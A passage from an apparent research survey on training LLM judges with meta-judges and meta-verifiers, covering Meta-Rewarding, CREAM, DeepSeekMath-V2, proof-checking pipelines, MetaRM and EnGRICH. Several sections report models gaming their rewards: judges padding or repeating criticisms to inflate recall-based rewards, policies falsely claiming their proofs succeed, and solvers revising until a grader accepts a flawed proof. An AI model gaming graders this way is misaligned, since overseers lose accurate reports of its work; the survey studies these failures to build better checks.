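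When the two versions agree completely, this is ordinary DPO. With a consistency of 0.73, the reversed order gets 27% of the weight, so the model learns less from rankings that change between rounds.

The ranking uses the increase in each answer's log-probability since the start of training, a measure that DPO itself relies on, rather than a written judgement. Wang and colleagues found that prompting models of this size to grade their own answers lowered performance from the first round. *Semantic Voting* (2025) likewise warns that self-judging assumes an ability to evaluate that smaller models may lack. Meta-Rewarding did improve a similar-sized model, which may be partly due to its grading examples and its averaging of 11 scores. The tests may also partly explain the different results, since GPT-4 graded Meta-Rewarding's answers while CREAM's benchmarks have answer keys.

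On five such benchmarks, plain self-rewarding reduced the average accuracy of a small Llama 2 model from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM ended at 50.5%. With Llama 3, plain self-rewarding raised the average only from 80.2% to 80.7%, while CREAM reached 83.4%. CREAM also made the rankings much more stable. Between the last two rounds of the Llama 3 experiment, their consistency was 0.92 with CREAM and 0.46 without it.

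However, CREAM's rankings were correct at most 70% of the time. Two successive versions of a model can agree on the wrong order, so checking their agreement reduces noise but doesn't remove the errors they share. A preference for high scores as regular as the one in Meta-Rewarding's second round would look very consistent.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares a model's written verdicts with the preferences implied by its own DPO training. The two often disagreed. The method trains them to agree and keeps only the answer pairs on which they do. The paper reports better alignment than its baselines, but both signals come from the same weights, so they may well share biases.

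### Separate judges and answers of known order

Using a separate model prevents training in one role from altering the other, but the separate model has its own biases. The Meta-Rewarding researchers tried choosing answer pairs with Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of their own model. After one round, the win rate was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% when the model judged itself, and they suspected the larger model had a length bias. Wang and colleagues had better results with an external reward model supplemented by the benchmarks' own labels. This raised Llama 2 to 59.4%, compared with 50.5% for CREAM, but did slightly worse than CREAM with Llama 3.

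Separating the meta-judge from the judges does not guarantee independence either. In one case study in *Judging with Many Minds*, two judges preferred a padded answer. The meta-judge adopted their preference when asked to select the best judgement, but not when it wrote its own conclusion. In another case, a misleading statement after the question swayed both the judges and the meta-judge.

A different approach is to produce answers whose quality ranking is known in advance. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) does this to train a judge of answers about images. A model generates answers at different quality levels, and the judge trains only on those of its judgements that match the intended ranking. This raised the accuracy of an 11-billion-parameter judge on VL-RewardBench from 0.38 to 0.51.

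Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, build such pairs anew in every round. One model, the Challenger, learns to write difficult tasks, and another, the Solver, learns to answer them. The judge is a separate reward model that learns from two kinds of pairs:

- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above the answer it gives in one attempt.

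Neither ordering uses the judge's own scores, so a bias toward high scores or long answers cannot determine the labels in the judge's training data. Chu and colleagues report that the system kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the rival methods declined after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended tasks. Retraining the judge also worked better than freezing it. The researchers argue that a frozen judge limits progress because once the Solver satisfies every distinction the judge can make, it can learn nothing more from the scores.

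The orderings are assumed to hold on average, so some pairs will be the wrong way round. The Challenger and the Solver start from the same model, so their answers should differ little in quality at first. An answer assembled from several partial solutions is also likely to be longer than a single attempt, which could teach the judge to favour length. Although the system generates its own tasks, the judge starts as an existing reward model, with preferences from its earlier training.

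J-Zero has no meta-judge, and it was compared with other self-play methods, not with Meta-Rewarding. Its ten rounds support retraining a judge on externally ordered pairs, but they don't show whether a model can grade its own judgements for that long without drifting. A more direct test would be to repeat Meta-Rewarding with the meta-judge frozen at its starting weights, and track the judge's average score and its agreement with people.

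## Checking whether the faults a critique names are real

The meta-judge in Meta-Rewarding had no outside standard for a good judgement, and it ended up choosing whichever judgement gave the higher score. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, trains its meta-verifier on critiques that mathematicians have rated. The meta-verifier also has a narrower task, which is to read a critique of a proof and check whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score.

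### How expert ratings enter the judge's reward

Shao and colleagues began with 17,503 contest problems that require proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and experts scored a random sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap scores 0. The judge first trained on two rewards. R_format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and R_score measures how close the judge comes to the expert:

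R_score = 1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

Experts then rated this judge's critiques. A critique gets 0 if none of its reported faults are real and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are real it gets 1, or 0.5 if its wording is inaccurate or its score doesn't fit the faults. The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, and its prediction is R_meta in the three-part reward described earlier:

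reward = R_format × R_score × R_meta

An example from Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, shows how the factors combine. A model tries to prove that, of all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. The proof shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but never shows that a shortest curve exists, and the experts marked this as a fatal error. There is also a minor slip over a sign. Under DeepSeek's rules the proof should score 0, and four possible critiques with the right layout would earn these rewards:

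| Critique | Score given | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the missing existence argument | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a different fatal fault | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Names only the sign slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reports no fault | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The critique that reports no fault gets full marks from the meta-verifier, because the written instructions require it to accept such a critique even if the proof contains obvious errors, and to ignore any praise of the proof. Only the expert's score brings the reward down to 0.

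Multiplying the factors also makes it safer for the judge to report no fault than to guess at one. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0.5 because of a minor error that the judge cannot locate. The judge earns 0.5 if it passes the proof and nothing if it guesses at a fault and is wrong.

Meta-verification is also used to train the policy, which writes a proof and then a critique of that proof. When a single prompt asked for both, the model tended to claim success even where the separate judge easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the self-critique a weight of 0.24, rewarding the self-critique for matching the judge's score and naming real faults. A policy that writes a fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if it correctly identifies the flaw and nothing if it calls the proof correct. However, the self-critique is now compared with the judge's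 score instead of an expert's. If the judge misses the flaw, a false claim of success receives the full reward, because the meta-verifier accepts a self-critique that reports no faults.

### Measuring the fall in invented faults

On held-out proofs, the average rating of the judge's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 after R_meta was added to the reward, while the accuracy of the judge's scores stayed the same. The ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the judge had just been trained to get high ratings from it. If the meta-verifier accepts certain kinds of invented fault, training makes those faults more common and the average still rises.

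Some of the rise could also come from the judge reporting fewer faults, since a critique that names none normally gets a 1. The unchanged score accuracy limits this explanation, because a judge that passed every proof would score the flawed ones wrongly. But a judge could drop a doubtful second or third fault from a critique without changing the score it gives the proof. Experts would have to rate critiques from before and after, without knowing which were which, to measure how many invented faults disappeared. Shao and colleagues report no such comparison.

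Ball (2025) makes a more direct claim in *CAPE*, which describes a method for training models to meet written requirements using the same three-factor reward. Ball states that judges report nonexistent issues 19% of the time without meta-verification and 4% with it, but gives no test set or sample size and doesn't say who decided whether an issue was real. The paper's ablations, which remove or replace parts of the method, don't cover meta-verification. It is also unclear whether the 4% describes a retrained judge or the output of a filter that deletes doubtful issues. A filter could bring the rate to zero by deleting every issue, so the figure means little without the share of real issues that survived. Ball did not release the full training data or the trained models, and the claim is best treated as untested.

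Kong and colleagues, at Shanghai AI Laboratory, provide a better test because their meta-verifier compares critiques with expert annotations. Experts annotated 888 model-written proofs, recording the first fatal error in each, any minor errors before it and the reasons. The meta-verifier, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, reads the annotation alongside the critique and is instructed not to regrade the proof. It agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. Its task is easier than that of DeepSeek's meta-verifier, but it requires an expert annotation for every proof.

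The two schemes also penalise different errors. Kong and colleagues give 1 for a full match with the experts, 0.75 for finding the fatal error with small omissions or false alarms, 0.5 for rejecting a flawed proof on poor grounds, and 0 for the wrong verdict. The four critiques in the table would get 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. DeepSeek's meta-verifier gives 0 to a critique that supports the right verdict with an invented fault, and full marks to one that misses every fault. Kong and colleagues would give these 0.5 and 0.

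The eleven models tested rejected an average of 57.5% of the flawed proofs, but their average score fell 12.3 points below that when the scoring also counted their reasons. A correct rejection can lose at most half its credit for poor reasons, so the reasons given for at least two in five correct rejections must have differed in some way from the experts' account. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence of a correct critique, though these figures don't give the rate of invented faults, because the difference may be only a missed minor error.

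Kong and colleagues also trained a judge in two ways and tested both versions on 94 proofs kept out of training. When rewarded only for its verdict, the judge rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs and accepted 65.5% of valid ones. When also rewarded for its reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted 66.1%. In DeepSeek's experiment, by contrast, the scores had become no more accurate. Kong's reward may help more because it rewards the judge for finding the error that the experts found, whereas R_meta rewards it for finding any real fault. The test is small, though, and the gain in rejections amounts to fewer than five proofs.

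### Labelling new proofs without experts

DeepSeek's meta-verifier can check a critique without an expert annotation, which makes the automatic labelling described earlier possible. In that procedure, the judge writes n critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier runs m checks on each critique that reports a fault. The proof gets the lowest score any critique gave it only if at least k of the critiques with that score pass.

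Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Five critiques find nothing wrong, two give the proof a 0 and one gives it 0.5. The meta-verifier confirms one of the critiques that gave a 0, by four checks to one, and rejects the other two. One confirmed critique is too few for a label of 0 but enough to rule out a label of 1, so the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert. If the meta-verifier had rejected all three, the proof would have entered the training data as correct.

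Raising k makes a good proof less likely to get a low label because of a false alarm, but it sends more proofs to experts. It doesn't change which proofs get a label of 1.

Shao and colleagues used only these labels in the last two rounds of training. They say the labels agreed well with experts in quality checks, but they don't give the agreement rate or the number of proofs checked. The most useful figure would be the share of proofs labelled 1 in which an expert could find a flaw.

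The meta-verifier cannot lower that share because it never receives the critiques that report no fault. It may add a false acceptance when it wrongly rejects a real fault. *Grading the Graders* (2026) suggests asking whether a verifier guarantees correctness, completeness or neither. A perfect meta-verifier would guarantee that the reported faults were correct, but whether the list was complete would still depend on the judge.

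Removing false alarms indirectly helps catch real flaws, because it makes it practical to sample many critiques of each proof. Suppose each critique of a valid proof has a 2% chance of inventing a fault, independently of the others. Only 27% of valid proofs would then get through 64 critiques without a false alarm. If the meta-verifier removes nine in ten of these alarms, 88% would get through. Without such a check, a developer who wants to keep valid proofs has to take fewer samples or ignore isolated reports of faults, and will then miss real flaws that only one critique would notice.

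### Flaws that more samples do not find

How well the n critiques protect against false acceptance depends on two quantities. Let s be the share of flawed proofs whose flaw no sample can find, and let q be the chance that one critique finds any other flaw and the meta-verifier confirms it. If the critiques are otherwise independent, the share of flawed proofs that pass is

miss rate = s + (1 − s)(1 − q)^n

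Shao and colleagues publish neither s nor q. For illustration, the table uses s = 0.03 and q = 0.1:

| Critiques (n) | Missed by chance | Total missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 41.8% | 44.8% |
| 16 | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| 32 | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 128 | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

At 64 critiques, the number DeepSeek used in its hardest competition tests, almost all the remaining misses come from s, and doubling the number again barely lowers the miss rate. Even a 3.1% miss rate can be a problem if most new proofs are flawed. If 90 of every 100 were flawed, about three of those would pass alongside the 10 valid ones, and more than a fifth of the proofs labelled correct would be wrong.

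The formula gives every findable flaw the same chance of detection, which is optimistic. Suppose instead that half of these flaws have a 19% chance of being found by each critique and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is still 10%, but 64 critiques now miss 28% of flawed proofs, because they find nearly all of the easy flaws and fewer than half of the hard ones. In practice, a flaw with a 1% chance of detection is much like one that no critique can find.

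A result from Kong and colleagues allows a rough estimate of s for a different judge. Their final system runs the judge eight times and accepts a proof only if all eight runs accept it. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) recommends such strict rules on the grounds that a reported error carries more information than an acceptance. Kong and colleagues' system rejected 85.0% of flawed proofs, up from 77.0% before the change. If 77.0% is the rate for one run and the runs were independent, eight runs would have missed fewer than one flawed proof in 100,000, but they missed 15%. Fitting the formula to the two rates puts s at about 15%, five times the value in the table. However, the test had only 94 proofs, and the estimate includes flaws that many more runs might have caught.

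The judge also repeated its false alarms, evidently objecting to the same valid proofs on nearly every run. Acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%, whereas it would have fallen to about 19% if the false alarms had been independent from run to run. A meta-verifier that doesn't share the judge's objection can correct this error, unlike repeated sampling.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, found a similar plateau on competition proofs. As they took more verdicts from one judge, the share of flawed proofs it could reject rose and then levelled off. The height of the plateau doesn't measure s directly, because it also partly reflects their cap on the share of valid proofs the judge could reject.

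The kinds of flaw that judges miss may explain part of s. Kong and colleagues classified the flaws in proofs that GPT-5.5 or a much weaker open model had wrongly accepted. For each model, nearly 90% of these proofs contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, or a structural fault, such as an incomplete argument. GPT-5.5 seldom left its own proofs incomplete, but it often failed to notice when other proofs were. The circle proof shows why this may be hard. A judge could check every calculation in it and find only the sign slip, because the serious problem is an existence argument that the proof leaves out.

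Revision can also raise s. In DeepSeek's competition tests, the model started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 critiques of each proof. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 critiques, for up to 16 rounds. Each round tends to fix the flaws that the critiques identify and leave the others, so the flawed proofs that survive are increasingly likely to contain flaws the judge cannot detect. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the solver and grader were copies of one model, and the solver kept revising a proof in response to the grader's comments until the grader almost completely accepted a deeply flawed solution.

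DeepSeek's tests also used the same model to write and judge the proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level proofs, reports trying this in separate calls, so that the judging call could not see the reasoning behind the proof. The model still accepted flawed proofs more often, and the developers switched to a more independent check. The paper gives no error rates for the comparison.

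The expert grading of DeepSeek's competition proofs is more reassuring. Experts judged that the model had fully solved 20 of the 24 problems from three competitions, and all 20 proofs had passed all 64 critiques. On the other four, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. This is the best evidence in the paper that critiques rarely miss flaws at this level, but 24 problems are too few to rule out a miss rate of several per cent.

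### Checking bug reports with prompts alone

A developer can build a similar check without training a meta-verifier. Huang and Yang (2025) did so for the International Mathematical Olympiad in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes a solution and improves it once. The same model, given a different prompt, then checks the solution step by step and writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification. An optional step reviews the report and deletes items that are not real faults. The solver then revises its solution, and it can dispute an item by explaining the step more clearly. The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes verification five times.

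The pipeline solved five of the six problems from 2025 with each of three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% in an outside evaluation that used the attempt each model selected as its best out of 32. Huang and Yang did not test the pipeline without the step that reviews the bug report, so the improvement can be attributed only to the pipeline as a whole.

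They also have no figures for the verifier's reliability. They report from long use that it seldom misses a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. In the formula, this means s is close to zero and q is high. Five runs are enough only if q is high. They miss about 1% of the findable flaws if q is 0.6, but 59% if q is 0.1.

### Searching harder for faults

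Nie and colleagues try to reduce the number of missed errors. Their system, OSVerify, has one component that proposes errors and another that validates them, because they assume that checking a named error is easier than finding an unknown one. The proposer splits the proof in two, splits each part again, and looks for errors in every piece as well as in the whole. The validator then labels each proposed error several times as not real, minor or substantial, and the error's score is the share of "substantial" labels. The proof's score is the highest of these error scores, since one substantial error is enough to invalidate a proof.

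They compared this with a vote among verdicts on the whole proof, setting each method's threshold so that it rejected at most 5% of valid proofs. With gpt-oss-120b in every role, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 38.4% with the vote to 70.4% on competition problems, and from 35.9% to 58.0% on research-level ones. Training the validator raised the shares to 89.6% and 62.3%, but slightly lowered the result on a third set of problems.

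Nie and colleagues trained the validator without expert ratings of critiques. For a valid proof, they counted every proposed error as false or minor. For a flawed one, they showed an untrained validator the reference answer and counted a proposed error as substantial only if at least three of five checks confirmed it. The labels still depend on knowing which proofs are valid and having reference answers, so this method moves the expert work to an earlier stage.

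Training also removed a false alarm that more sampling could not. On the competition problems, no threshold let the untrained validator accept every valid proof and reject even one flawed proof. It must therefore have confirmed a false or minor objection to at least one valid proof as consistently as it confirmed any real error. The trained validator could accept every valid proof and still reject 85.8% of the flawed ones.

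Even so, more than a third of the flawed research-level proofs passed the best version. Nie and colleagues chose weaker models to imitate problems that are too hard for a model, so a stronger judge would probably miss fewer flawed proofs on the same test. But the miss rate matters most for problems that are hard for the best available judge, and experts also take longest to label those problems.

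Critiques from another model may expose flaws that the first model cannot detect in its own work. In *STELLAR COLOSSEUM*, Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) ran a proof-writing system separately with two Google models on 300 research-level theorems. It solved 54.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. They then submitted the Pro proof if at least five of eight critiques by Flash approved it, and the Flash proof otherwise, which raised the result to 71.0%. Relying on the Pro system's internal verifier instead gave 64.7%, and a perfect choice between the two proofs would have given 77.3%. An automated grader with access to the correct proofs produced all of these scores. The comparison favours outside critiques, but the two selection methods also check proofs differently, so using a different model may not explain the whole gap.

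## Meta reward models trained on human critiques

A meta-verifier for proofs checks whether a reported fault exists. In an essay or a chat reply, a real fault can have no bearing on which answer is better, so a meta-judge also has to identify which points matter. Several research groups train meta-judges to do this using the reasons people wrote down when comparing two answers.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

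A judge that chooses between two answers will be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge picked the better answer for its structure and said both were factually correct. A human reviewer had picked the same answer because the other one blamed the revolution mainly on a weak king.

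The Alibaba researchers used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compare two answers and explain their choice, to measure how often correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. For each correct verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the judge's critique with the human one, and the judge's critique counted as flawed if the two had too little in common. Critiques were flawed in 26.10% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.62% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% from a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. In a parallel test on mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning, because a number is much harder to guess than a choice between A and B.

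These rates depend heavily on the measure, since a critique also counts as flawed if it gives a good reason that the human left out. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro merge several reviewers' comments into one reference and check each critique against it. They found a rate of only 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter measure, the share of the human's separate reasons that appear among the judge's top five. Even the best models recovered only about 40%.

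Judges with similar accuracy can also differ greatly in how often their reasons are wrong. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that picked the better answer in 74.1% and 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but gave the wrong reasons for 40.0% and 59.0% of their correct verdicts. When each judge supplied the reward for training the same policy, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving on outside tests only with the first judge and got much worse with the second. Two judges are too few to show that the reasons caused the difference.

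Training on verdicts alone can make a judge's reasons worse. It raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed no such increase. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the larger judge only if its verdict was correct and its critique matched a reference, its share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons fell to 29.2%. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and did the matching in the tests, so part of this improvement may be closer agreement with Gemini. Where the training data had no human comments, Gemini wrote a justification for the known preference. Liu and colleagues had excluded such text when they trained DeepSeek's filter.

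### A test on 49 critiques

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a meta-judge can recognise a flawed critique without help. They sampled 49 comparisons from HelpSteer3, each with a judge's critique and a human one, and labelled the judge's critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. They then asked three models to rate each critique's accuracy, given only the conversation and the two answers.

In the alternative method, the same models received only the judge's critique and the human one, without the conversation or the answers, and counted how many points the two critiques shared. One version counted all the points and another only the *core* ones, which are strong enough to decide the comparison on their own. The counts give three measures:

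precision = shared points / points in the judge's critique

recall = shared points / points in the human critique

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows how often each method agreed with the researchers' labels.

| Model | No human critique | Core points, F1 | All points, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5% (36 of 49) | 91.8% (45) | 93.9% (46) |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.0% (24) | 85.7% (42) | 81.6% (40) |
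| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% (13) | 73.5% (36) | 75.5% (37) |

The human critique shows the model which points decided the comparison. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* gives an example in which a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini preferred the right response, partly because that response labelled its advertisements as under 100 characters. It did label them that way, so a meta-judge that checked only this observation would approve it. The experts counted the characters, found that the other response broke the limit, and noticed that it never named the product. A model with their list doesn't have to assess the advertisements itself to see that o3-mini missed both points. Comparing a judge's reasons with such a list seems to need little skill, since a weaker and a stronger model gave almost the same scores (R² = 0.983).

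All three models improved with the human critique, by 9, 18 and 23 items out of 49, which is enough to show that the critique helped. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because an accuracy of 73.5% on 49 items is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 84%. The evidence for choosing between core points and all points is even weaker, because the two columns on the right differ by only one or two items for each model.

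A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 49 critiques were correct. Without the human critique, GPT-4o-mini scored far below chance, which could happen if it approved almost everything and most of the critiques were flawed. If it approved all of them, 13 were correct, and a program that rejected every critique would have scored 73.5%, as high as Gemini without the human critique and GPT-4o-mini with it.

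The instructions also differed. The unaided models had to rate whether a critique was accurate, while the comparison prompt called for decisive reasons. An accurate but trivial critique does well only by the first standard. Giving the unaided models the same definition of a decisive reason would show how much of the gain comes from the human text.

### Predicting the score where no human critique exists

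Wang and colleagues used the comparison with human critiques to train a judge. The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 + λ · process if the verdict is right

Here *process* is 1 if the F1 for core points, as measured by GPT-5-mini, is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. If the human critique names a fatal error, that error counts as its only core point. A judge that finds the error and adds one other core point has an F1 of 0.67 and earns the bonus. If it adds two, its F1 is exactly 0.5 and it gets no bonus, even if both are valid.

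This reward requires a human critique for every question, but only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had one. To estimate the reward for the rest, the researchers trained a meta reward model, MetaRM. It starts from the same model as the judge, with the final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Its input is the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. It learns to predict the reward defined above by minimising the squared error on pairs that have human critiques. Unlike the target for DeepSeek's filter, MetaRM's target therefore reflects the judge's reasons as well as its verdict.

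On a pair without a human critique, a judge with the right verdict receives

1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

and a judge with the wrong verdict still receives 0. MetaRM can therefore add a bonus but cannot make a wrong verdict pay. This restriction matters more for some models than for others. When MetaRM's score replaced the whole reward on these pairs, the average result of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge rose slightly. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge fell from 52.0% to 35.6% on RewardBench 2, a test in which the judge has to pick the best of four answers.

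### Updating MetaRM during training

As the judge trains, its critiques change, and a MetaRM trained on the old ones becomes less accurate. The researchers therefore update MetaRM at every step. The judge writes new critiques for pairs with and without human critiques. GPT-5-mini scores those that have a human counterpart, and MetaRM trains on these scores, then scores the rest. This requires no more human critiques, because each existing one can be used to grade any number of the judge's critiques.

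To compare this with a frozen MetaRM, the researchers split HelpSteer3 in two and withheld the human critiques from one half. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, on seven benchmarks for different rewards used on that half.

| Reward where human critiques are withheld | Qwen judge, 7B | Llama judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict and frozen MetaRM | 54.9 | 62.7 |
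| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5 | 63.6 |

The frozen MetaRM agreed less and less with Gemini's comparisons as training went on, while the updated one stayed accurate. The effect on the judge was small, at 0.6 and 0.8 points, and Wang and colleagues give no margin of error. Updating MetaRM too fast, with twice the learning rate and two passes over the data at each step, left the Qwen judge at 54.1%, below its score with the frozen MetaRM.

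The updated MetaRM did about as well as human critiques for both halves. But both halves came from the same dataset, and the researchers warn that the result may not hold for other kinds of questions. They also note that critiques from HelpSteer3 may not suit populations with different preferences.

In the main experiment, on all 164,062 pairs, the paper's table lists an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter judge, but the judge's seven individual scores average 63.4%. The same judge trained on verdicts alone reached 61.6%, so the reward for reasons added 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the printed average implies. A 32-billion-parameter version reached 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the best rival judge built on the same model. The researchers did not train a verdict-only version at that size, so some of this lead may come from their training data.

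The benefit was larger when they used the 7-billion-parameter judge to choose among answers. Given eight candidate programs for each task, it picked one that passed the tests 86.0% of the time. The verdict-only judge did so 75.0% of the time, slightly below the programming model's 77.1% without any selection. On mathematics problems the two judges were closer, at 67.6% and 66.0%. The researchers also trained a policy with each judge, and four other models chose the answers of the policy trained with the new judge over those of the other policy by 52.3% to 39.4%.

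### How the judge learned to pad its critiques

Recall scored highest of any measure in the 49-item test when Gemini did the counting, but it failed as a training reward. Each criticism was another chance to match a human point, so the judge learned to write a very large number of them, and its reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

F1, which penalises extra points, worked for longer, but in extended runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism, its critiques became very long, and its reward for reasons rose while its reward for verdicts fell. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini to give 0 to any critique that repeats itself. The human critiques had not changed, so the weakness lay in the model that compared them with the judge's. Even on ordinary critiques, GPT-5-mini's comparison differed from the hand labels in seven of the 49 cases. MetaRM learns from these imperfect scores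 and adds its own prediction errors, a small case of the over-optimisation that layered rewards can produce.

The reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* could have the same weakness as recall. It multiplies the verdict's reward by the *average precision* of the judge's list of reasons, which is highest when the reasons that match human ones come first. Each judge reason can match only one human reason, so one vague remark can't count several times. But an unmatched reason at the end of the list doesn't lower the reward, and the paper sets no limit on the list's length during training. The method did increase the share of human reasons the judge recovered, from 25% to 37%.

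### Turning human critiques into criteria

A single score can show that a critique fell short, but not which point the judge missed. *EnGRICH* uses human critiques to train a meta-judge, MetaCritic, that identifies the missing points. Its rubric generator reads the question and the two answers and lists one to five key points that a good critique should cover. Its verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique.

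If m points are matched, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

and a right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q. With four key points, a critique that covers two correctly and omits the others scores 0.67. If it misstates one of those two instead of omitting it, the score falls to 0.57. Claims that have nothing to do with the key points do not enter the formula. A judge can therefore invent a fault at no cost, provided that it does not contradict a key point, whereas an invented core point lowers the F1 that Wang and colleagues use.

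The researchers had human critiques for 12,000 training pairs and only preference labels for another 48,000. Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, first turned the human critiques into reference rubrics, and the rubric generator learned to write similar ones without seeing the human text. The generator then continued to train alongside the judge. On pairs with human critiques, its reward was higher when its rubric ranked the judge's critiques in the same order as the reference rubric did. On the other pairs, its reward was higher when its rubric ranked critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Four fifths of the data therefore gave the generator no direct evidence about which reasons are good.

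The key points also help when all eight of the judge's critiques of a pair reach the wrong verdict. These critiques all earn 0, so they provide no training signal. The judge then revises one of them, using the key points and their labels as hints but without being told the right answer. If the new verdict is right, the revised critique replaces the original.

The table shows the average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in per cent, for judges built on two open models.

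| Training reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Verdict and matching reasons, as in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Verdict and MetaRM, as in Wang and colleagues | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| *EnGRICH* | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In this rerun, MetaRM scored 0.3 points higher than verdict-only training with one model and 0.2 lower with the other. The developers of a competing method ran the comparison with fewer training pairs and different starting models, so it isn't a strict replication. Together with the 1.9 points in the original experiment, the rerun suggests that MetaRM does little for verdict accuracy. The method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* was at a disadvantage because it could train only on the 12,000 pairs with human critiques.

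*EnGRICH* also depends on updating the meta-judge. When the researchers froze the rubric generator after its initial training, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, below the 67.4% it reached when trained on verdicts alone. Using MetaCritic only on pairs with human critiques also gave 67.4%. Accuracy and critique quality still rose as the researchers increased the number of human critiques from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 preference labels.

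The evidence that the critiques improved comes from another model, GPT-5.5, which compared them with human critiques. It found that 17.1% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had flawed critiques, against 25.8% without the reward for reasons. For the Qwen judge, the figures were 28.1% and 34.2%. GPT-5.5 also graded MetaCritic's key points and labels, as well as some of the answers that other models revised using the judge's critiques. No people graded any of the new critiques.

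The seven benchmarks have their own preference labels, most of them from people, and a few other tests use programs or answer keys. On IFEval, which a program grades, a policy scored 84.8% before training, 83.7% after training with the verdict-only judge, 84.1% with the MetaRM judge and 87.1% with the *EnGRICH* judge. Since no model graded these answers, a bias shared with GPT-5.5 cannot explain the gain.

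## When a second judge removes error and when it repeats it

A meta-judge that filters verdicts before a vote improves the result only if it keeps correct verdicts more often than wrong ones. It may do this on some items and not on others. A short calculation gives the exact condition for a single item and shows how a bias shared by the judge and the meta-judge can make the result worse than it would be without the filter.

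### The condition for one item

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers many times and picks the better one in a share p of its samples. A meta-judge keeps each correct verdict with probability a and each wrong one with probability b. Correct verdicts that survive the filter then make up p·a of all the samples, and wrong ones that survive make up (1 − p)·b. With enough samples, the filtered majority is right when

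p·a > (1 − p)·b

which rearranges to

p > b / (a + b)

Without a filter, a and b are both 1, and the judge has to be right more than half the time. A meta-judge that keeps 80% of correct verdicts and 40% of wrong ones lowers this threshold to 0.4/1.2, or one third. If p is 0.4, the unfiltered vote picks the wrong answer. Filtering 100 verdicts leaves 32 correct and 24 wrong, so the vote picks the right answer.

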